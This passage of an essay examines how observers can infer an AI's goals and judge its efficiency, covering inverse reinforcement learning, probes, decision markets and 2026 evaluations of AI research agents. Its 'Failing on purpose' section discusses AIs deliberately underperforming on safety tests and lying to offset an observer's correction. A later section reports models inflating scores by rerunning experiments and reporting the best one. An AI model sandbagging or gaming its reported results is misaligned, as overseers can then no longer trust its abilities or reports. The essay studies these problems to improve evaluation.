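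The theorem also matters for an assistant that tries to serve someone whose goal it doesn't know. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that however cautiously the assistant plans, there is some goal for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. But in the van example, the third explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. It only adds a minus sign in front of every score and replaces "highest" with "lowest." Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, a goal and its opposite are always about equally simple.

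Two other explanations fit any agent. One is that it has no goal and just follows its policy, and the other is that its goal is to do exactly what it does. Neither requires much information beyond the policy. Since every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, none can be much simpler than these two.

The explanation people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these buyers would have to include the size of each effect. This claim about length is supported by an argument rather than a proof. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which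 the sensible explanation was a single character.

This matters a great deal for judging instrumental efficiency, which depends on what the agent wants, but not for predicting where the van will go.

### Assuming that the agent is competent

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* build programs that infer goals from behavior, usually by assuming that the agent chooses well apart from random slips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists independently developed very similar methods for studying consumers. Using inverse reinforcement learning, researchers inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and then recommended routes that were 16 to 24 percent better by their measure. An earlier program predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes that taxi drivers took in Pittsburgh. The inferred goals are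 good for prediction, but a wrong goal combined with a wrong model of how people plan could have predicted the same routes.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), many goals will fit even a perfectly competent agent's behavior, however much data the observer has. For example, paying a driver $5 for entering a town and charging $5 for leaving it makes trips through the town no more attractive, so an observer couldn't detect these payments from the driver's routes. (If the driver cares less about later payments, the charge has to be slightly larger.) This kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the driver ranks the routes in the same order with or without the payments.

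An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its goals than perfect choices do. If an AI driving a van always takes the highway, it could be saving one minute or twenty. If it sometimes takes the slower road, and it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, then how often it takes that road shows how strongly it prefers the highway. But this works only if the observer is right about how the AI makes mistakes.

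Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied which wrong assumptions about an agent most distort an observer's inferences about its preferences. Misjudging how noisy the agent's choices are does no harm, since it makes all the preferences look stronger or weaker without changing their order. Misjudging how much the agent cares about the future can lead to severe errors. Suppose an AI discounts the future by 1 percent a year and pays $30 to plant a tree that will be worth $100 in a century. At that rate, the $100 is worth about $37 today, so planting makes sense. An observer who assumes a rate of 2 percent thinks it is worth only about $14, and concludes that the AI either made a mistake or values trees for their own sake.

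Skalse and Abate prove that however small the observer's error about the discount rate, there are goals for which the observer will infer a goal almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds for errors about the effects of the agent's actions. These are worst cases, and the typical error may be much smaller, but an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't easily tell whether that goal is one of the bad cases.

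*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test the effect of wrong assumptions about how people choose. In one, a person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a small nearby reward, unaware of a larger one farther away. A program that modeled the person's choices as noisy but otherwise rational inferred that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more to them. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the program was given the person's actual bias, that bias sometimes even made the goal easier to infer.

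An observer could try to learn the AI's biases from data, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that an attempt to learn biases and goals in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behavior is limited by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that behavior alone cannot separate biases from goals.

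Another approach is to assume a limit on how bad the agent's choices can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each agent falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. They keep only the goals that satisfy this limit for every agent, so observing more agents who share a goal can shrink the list but never lengthen it. If the agents vary enough, this method can recover the right set of goals even if none of the agents is close to optimal. In the van example, assuming that the AI always gets at least 90 percent of the best score would exclude the other two explanations and leave the one in which the AI is competent. It would not exclude a goal that gives every route the same score, and Kim and colleagues need extra assumptions to remove such trivial goals.

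The observer has to get the limit from something other than the agent's behavior. Using this limit also means assuming that the agent is nearly efficient, so an observer who infers the goal this way can't then use that goal to test whether the agent is efficient.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows an agent's goal is still uncertain about its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that wants to help as many patients as possible and has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Of five equally common kinds of patient, treatment A helps three and treatment B helps two, so the AI prescribes A.

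Some patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a level normally found in only two of the five kinds of patient. In one model of the disease, treatment A now helps four kinds and treatment B helps one, while in another, A helps two and B helps four. Both models fit all the earlier cases equally well, so the observer can't know which treatment the AI will prefer. If the AI switches to B, an observer who believes the first model will think it has made an error, though it may not have.

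In other cases, behavior narrows the possibilities. Bellot et al. give a formula for when an observer can rule out an action in new conditions. Ruling one out is easier if those conditions were already common in the old data.

### How people manage it

People infer each other's goals every day, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone.

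Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, believe that his confidence is justified, and want to flatter him by losing. Two opposite goals would lead her to make the same choice. Her friends could probably work out her goal by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but they would rely on many assumptions about people.

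These assumptions are less reliable for AI. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people are fairly sure what drives an animal, such as food or fear, and can use this to work out what it believes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Knowing what developers trained a model to do is useful evidence, but training may have given it a somewhat different goal.

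### A hidden goal for every mistake

Someone who believes that an AI is efficient can explain away any apparent mistake by supposing that the AI had a different goal. If it loses money, perhaps it wanted to lose money. Every agent is perfectly efficient at doing exactly what it does. The claim that an AI is efficient for some goal or other is therefore empty, because no behavior could refute it.

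A milder excuse for an apparent error is that the AI must have seen something the observer missed. This is reasonable for a chess program because people have checked its moves. If a player has analyzed 1,000 moves that looked like mistakes and found that 990 were sound, the next odd move is probably sound too. A new AI in a field where nobody can check the results has no such record to support the excuse.

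People don't excuse a company's apparent mistakes by assuming it had an unknown goal. Arbital observes that business history is full of obvious mistakes, and that nobody questions these accounts the way they would question a report of large, predictable errors in share prices. A company might have had a secret reason for a bad decision, but readers expect evidence of it. It seems fair to expect evidence from someone who defends an AI's bad decision in the same way.

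### How to test for efficiency

An observer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a goal in advance, such as winning chess games or delivering parcels quickly, and asking whether the AI is efficient at it, meaning that it achieves the goal as well as possible, whatever other goals it may have. An observer who finds a faster delivery route than the AI's has shown that the AI is not efficient at delivering parcels quickly, and doesn't have to decide whether it made a mistake or chose the slower route to serve another goal.

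In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a small language model find its way through grids of open squares and walls, and compared its moves with the best moves calculated by a standard search method. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, which suggests that it was trying to reach the goal but lacked ability. An agent that didn't care about the goal would have less reason to do worse on harder grids.

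The researchers also tested for consistency by rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, and the model did about equally well. They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Relative to the assigned goal, these are errors in a predictable direction, so the model isn't efficient. The results don't show whether it had come to want keys or wrongly expected to need one.

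An observer could run a further experiment by telling the model that the grid contains no door, or by making the detour to the key longer. A model that mistakenly expects a door should change its behavior when told there isn't one, while a model that wants keys should be less willing to fetch them as the detour grows. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer who can design enough situations can in principle identify an agent's goal, apart from differences that don't affect which actions are best. But their proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally. For an imperfect agent, the observer has to assume something about how mistakes differ from desires. It seems sensible to assume that mistakes respond to information, although some human biases persist even after people are warned about them.

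Evidence from inside the model can also help. In the poker game, anyone who could read Alice's mind like a computer program would see whether she had based her decision on the cards or on Bob's confidence. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried something similar with a language model on a grid. They trained simple programs, called *probes*, to read the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and estimated its preferences from its choices. They could then split the value lost by its moves into two parts:

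- the loss from not knowing the situation exactly, which even the best choice couldn't have avoided
- the loss from choosing worse than its own beliefs and preferences recommended, which they call the *belief-action gap*

The total loss was 0.681 when the model had to answer at once and 0.582 when it could reason first. The gap made up 0.467 of the first total and 0.268 of the second. In three cases the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A false belief does not easily explain this, and a goal of hitting walls seems unlikely.

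The numbers are less certain than these three cases. Okcu and her co-authors inferred the preferences by assuming that the model chose noisily but rationally, which is the kind of assumption in question. The inferred preferences predicted only 45 percent of the new moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model preferred. Editing the model's internal activity also had little effect on its moves, so the model may not use a belief that a probe can read.

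### An event study for AI

Event studies largely avoid the joint hypothesis problem by looking at only a few days around a piece of news. A similar method should work for an AI whose goals are unknown, as long as those goals stay the same while the news arrives.

Suppose an AI buys used vans and usually bids $2,000 more than an observer thinks they are worth. It may overestimate them, or it may have a use for them that the observer doesn't know about. Then the manufacturer announces that one model needs a $500 repair. Whatever the reason for the extra $2,000, the AI should immediately lower its bids for that model by about $500. If it lowers them by $200 on the first day and $300 over the following week, with no further news, it has reacted too slowly. An observer who found the same delay after many announcements could predict the direction of the AI's next bid changes.

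This test can show that an AI handles news badly, but not whether the original $2,000 was a mistake. It also fails if the news affects the hidden goal. An AI that buys vans for spare parts may not care about the repair. Similarly, an announcement in finance can change a company's risk as well as its expected profits.

### Failing on purpose

All of these tests become less reliable if an AI might deliberately do badly. Arghal and colleagues mention that a system with different goals could fail a safety test because failing is useful to it. The observer can't solve this by choosing the goal in advance, because the AI may not adopt it. An AI that scores well without cheating must have the ability being tested, but one that scores poorly may have the ability and not have used it.

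An observer can sometimes detect a careless attempt to fail. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, give or take 4. An AI that gets only 5 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. An AI that solves hard problems but fails easier ones of the same kind also deserves suspicion. But an AI that imitated a weaker one well enough would show neither sign, so passing these checks doesn't prove that an AI was trying.

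Probes might detect the right answer in the AI's internal state, but this wouldn't prove that it failed on purpose. The same was true of the model that walked into walls, which apparently had no motive to fail. The AI's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted their model and made it choose a move at once. Its choice had typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, well before a decision appeared in the text. The text after that point may therefore reveal little about why it chose that move.

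An observer can sometimes correct an AI's estimates without knowing why they are wrong. If an AI's reports of the fish in a lake are always 10 tons too low, the observer can add 10 tons whether the AI is mistaken or lying. The reason matters once the AI learns about the correction. If it is lying to stop people from fishing, it may start reporting 20 tons too few to offset the correction, while a mistaken AI has no reason to do so. The observer therefore has to keep comparing the reports with actual fish counts.

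## Does efficiency extend from estimates to actions?

Markets are a poor model for choosing actions, because a price is only an estimate. Someone who knows how many fish are in a lake still has to decide how many to catch. A fishing company's share price reflects what traders think the company is worth, but its managers choose where to send the boats.

Arbital illustrates the gap between estimating and choosing with a thorium reactor. Suppose someone spends $100 million to attract traders to a market meant to design one. If markets could choose as well as they estimate, the final design would be at least as good as any that an engineer had proposed before trading began, unless the engineer had misjudged the proposal. Nobody knows how to set up a market that would design a reactor this well.

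### Betting on decisions

The *decision market*, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, comes closer. Suppose a company's board is thinking of replacing the chief executive. It opens two markets in the company's shares. Trades in the first count only if the board replaces her, trades in the second count only if it keeps her, and the board cancels the rest. If a share costs $112 in the first market and $104 in the second, traders seem to think replacing her would add $8 a share, so the board replaces her.

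Efficiency can fail to extend from estimates to actions because only the chosen option is ever tested. Suppose a company will follow whichever of two plans has the higher market price. Plan A trades at its true value of $100. Plan B trades at $110, but one trader knows that it is worth only $80. In an ordinary market, she would keep selling B until its price was close to $80. Here she should stop at $101, which earns her more than $20 a share if the company goes ahead with B. If she pushes the price below $100, the company will choose A and cancel all her trades.

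A good plan can also stay undiscovered. If B is worth $120 but trades at $90, a trader who can afford to raise the price only to $95 gains nothing by doing so, because the company still chooses A. Nobody then finds out what B would have earned.

Prices can also mislead if the board knows things that traders don't. Suppose replacing the chief executive would always add $5 to the value of a share, and that shares are otherwise worth $100 if the company is healthy and $60 if it is secretly in trouble. Traders believe the chance of trouble is 75 percent if the board replaces her and 25 percent if it keeps her. They will pay 0.25 × 105 + 0.75 × 65 = $75 a share in the market conditional on replacing her, and 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = $90 in the market conditional on keeping her. Going by these prices, replacing her would lower the value of a share by $15.

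A company can fix both problems by making the decision partly at random. Suppose it chooses the plan with the higher price with 95 percent probability and the other plan with 5 percent, then divides all gains and losses on the chosen plan by that plan's probability. A trade on B then has the same expected profit whichever plan is ahead, since 0.95 × 1/0.95 and 0.05 × 1/0.05 are both 1. The trader who knows that B is worth $80 no longer has a reason to stop at $101. But one time in twenty, the company must carry out the plan it thinks is worse and settle bets at twenty times their usual size. That may be acceptable when choosing between two web pages, but it is hardly acceptable when the decision is about a reactor.

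Even a perfect decision market only compares options that somebody has proposed. If a reactor design involves 100 yes-or-no choices, there are more than 10^30 possible designs, and nobody can open a market for each.

### What the agent has to be able to do

An efficient agent has to find good options as well as compare them. Arbital's rule for such an agent is that if plan Y looks to a person like a better way to serve the agent's goal than plan X, the agent won't choose X unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. The rule is more reliable the less often the agent blunders.

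Suppose a listener is 95 percent sure that Y is better, then sees the agent choose X. If the listener is wrong about Y, the agent had a 50 percent chance of choosing X. The table shows how the listener should interpret the choice.

| How often the agent chooses X when Y is better | Chance that this choice was a blunder |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
| Never | 0% |

If the agent makes this kind of mistake one time in ten, the listener has probably spotted a real one. If the rate is one in a thousand, the listener's analysis is probably wrong, even though the listener started out 95 percent sure of it.

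For the rule to hold, the agent must be able to think of Y. Arbital says the agent must search at least as wide a range of strategies as people do. One commenter there, considering whether Google Maps is efficient at choosing routes, estimates that when its directions look stupid, there is about a 40 percent chance that they are. A program that compares only the roads on its map will never suggest a shortcut that the map leaves out.

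The agent must also judge Y correctly, and here efficient estimates do help. Suppose it estimates the value of every plan and picks the highest. If an observer who has seen all the estimates can't predict an error in any of them, then

E[ value of X | I ] = estimate of X,

and the same is true of Y and every other plan. The plan with the highest estimate is therefore also the best choice given everything the observer knows. So an agent that is epistemically efficient about the values of its options is instrumentally efficient among the options it compares.

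Even if an agent's errors average zero over all plans, it can reliably choose plans that it has overestimated and miss better ones. Suppose an agent knows that one well-tested plan is worth exactly 55. It also has 100 untested plans, each worth 50, and its estimate of each is 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. About half the untested plans will look worth 60, so the agent picks one of those and gets 50. An observer who knows how the estimates came about would choose the tested plan.

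Finally, the agent must be able to carry out Y. An AI without a phone makes no mistake by emailing a factory for a spare part, even if a person can see that phoning would be quickest. Arbital's definition also compares only strategies within the same domain, so the possibility of winning by unplugging the opponent's computer does not make a chess program that sticks to legal moves inefficient at chess.

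### Peppers and mushrooms

A market may not have a single set of goals. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in a public debate with Yudkowsky and discussed it with Nate Soares the next morning.

Wentworth discussed theorems about when a system behaves like an agent with consistent goals. Such a system must not let anyone drain it of resources through a series of trades, and it must not pass up guaranteed gains. For example, someone who refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms, passes up a guaranteed gain of one mushroom. Wentworth argued that markets meet the first condition but not the second.

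Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob, who accept only trades that they prefer to what they have. Nobody can drain this market, because no series of such trades can leave either of them with less of everything. But its choices depend on who owns what. Let Alice, who prefers peppers, rate her goods by

peppers × peppers × mushrooms,

and let Bob, who prefers mushrooms, rate his by

peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms.

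The market holds 60 peppers and 30 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 20 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If Alice owns everything, she accepts because the trade raises her rating from 108,000 to 128,000, but if Bob does, he refuses because it lowers his from 54,000 to 32,000. An agent that cared only about the total number of peppers and mushrooms would give the same answer both times.

Soares replied that the market could still have consistent preferences about who gets what. Wentworth then described two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first offer and Bob refuses the second, so neither trade happens. Together, the trades would have given Alice two more peppers and left Bob with the same number of mushrooms.

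Soares thinks that clever traders would not pass up those peppers. They would accept both offers, and Alice would give Bob a pepper, so that each ended up one pepper ahead. Wentworth pointed out that this requires a side deal at a price other than the market price. Soares answered that people who want more goods would fight to be able to make such deals.

He also believes good enough reasoners could manage without side deals. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a coin toss will decide which of two offers they get. Under one, Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1. Under the other, Bob gains $1 million and Alice loses $1. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains $499,999.50 on average, although one of them will end up losing $1.

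Soares admits that Alice and Bob need some shared idea of what is fair, because their preferences alone don't determine how to divide the gain. This is a bigger obstacle than he suggests, because if Alice can't tell how much Bob cares about mushrooms, Bob has a reason to exaggerate, and the deal may fall through. For much the same reason, wage negotiations sometimes end in strikes that cost both sides money.

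Soares and Wentworth ended up disagreeing less about existing systems than about very capable ones. Soares granted that many systems today are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding being drained of resources. He also said he had only ever meant that anything good enough at pursuing goals will have efficient estimates, not that everything with efficient estimates pursues goals. Wentworth still thinks markets describe most people better than ideal agents do, and he hopes to learn about AI from them.

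Soares's reply is more convincing for a single AI than for a market. Developers can train one system on its overall results, so passing up a gain lowers its score, and training has some tendency to correct this. A group of AIs working for different owners is more like Alice and Bob.

### Are companies efficient?

Unlike markets, companies choose plans, and some people say they are already superintelligences. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* agrees that companies can far outperform individuals on work that many people can share. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than to pick its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who voted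 on their moves over the internet.

Arbital compares corporate strategy to Go rather than to designing an airliner. Companies often act less wisely than their smartest employees would, and outsiders can often see a better plan. Prediction markets can combine many people's forecasts, but nobody knows a comparable way to combine their judgment about strategy. Managers also have their own interests, and may avoid a profitable decision because they could be personally liable if it went wrong. If companies were instrumentally efficient, a customer with a well-written contract could buy the best reactor design that people can imagine.

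A company's share price can be efficient even when the company is making an obvious mistake. Suppose its shares would be worth $110 if it dropped a failing product, but everyone expects its managers to keep the product, so the efficient price is $100. A trader who sees the mistake can't profit from it by buying a few shares, because the managers will go on making it.

Someone could buy the whole company and drop the product. But Fama reported that the shares of takeover targets rise by more than 15 percent on average around the announcement, so the buyer might have to pay about $115 for a $100 share that could be worth $110 without the product. Takeovers therefore correct only fairly large mistakes. Arbital's claim that outsiders can't profit from correcting a company's errors is too strong as a general rule, but it probably holds for many errors that cost a company 10 percent of its value.

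The Arbital commenter who objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency was mainly defending the comparison of AI with companies. The commenter thinks that when an AI becomes smarter than people in every way, people find it harder to contribute anything useful, but neither the safety problem nor the AI's economic value changes in kind. The commenter also thinks that an idealized company is a better starting point than an idealized person for imagining an AI, and that many methods for making AI pursue the intended goals would also work on organizations. As a first step, the commenter is willing to assume only that an AI is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

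The reply adds that market prices and game-playing programs are familiar examples of efficiency, and that the concept separates a superintelligence from weaker things such as companies. It also claims that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain can't matter, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This goes too far. By Arbital's own account, there were about ten years when chess programs beat every human player but people could still sometimes find better moves than the programs did.

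### Two tests on AI research

Two studies from October 2026 tested how well AI systems choose actions in AI research, where people badly want to know the answer.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better way to improve a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

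By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training considerably, and Sol seems to have copied older methods. When the researchers adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that the task didn't permit, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best one. If chance typically shifts scores by 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew about this effect, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

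Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by reproducing part of it. Fable 5 tried again, this time with access to the original paper. None of them matched the human result. So even an AI that can think of a good plan may fail to recognize how good the plan is or to carry it out.

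SDPO's inventors could therefore have named a better action than these models took. But SDPO is a published success, and most human experts starting from the same place with the same resources would probably not have discovered it either.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with experts more directly. They wrote eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model or expert being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, an average of three per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

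The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. At that efficiency, an expert who used all 40 hours would have needed only about 17 to do as well. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Models did better here than in Epoch AI's test partly because the problems were easier to judge. After each experiment, the model learned its score on practice data similar to the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld these scores and the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four problems. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who did have the scores. The drop could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the model's choices depended on having good estimates.

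The problems also didn't require a new invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions against published research, and none contained a wholly new component. The experts' submissions didn't either. Most of the experts' submissions and most of the models' better ones combined known methods.

A model can choose experiments well without predicting their results very accurately. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Random variation in training limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models had closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of simply guessing that the score would be the same as last time. To choose well, a model only has to predict which experiment will turn out better, so errors that affect all its options equally don't matter.

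Experts might still be able to improve on Opus 5.5's choices, so its lead doesn't make it instrumentally efficient relative to them. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much the results of identical runs varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Like the agent with 100 untested plans, it risked choosing an option that only looked best by chance. An expert could advise it to repeat its most promising experiments, though this would use computing time and might not raise its final score.

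A more direct test would measure whether the model's experiments get better results when experts can suggest changes. In many ordinary jobs, people can probably still help models a lot. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.
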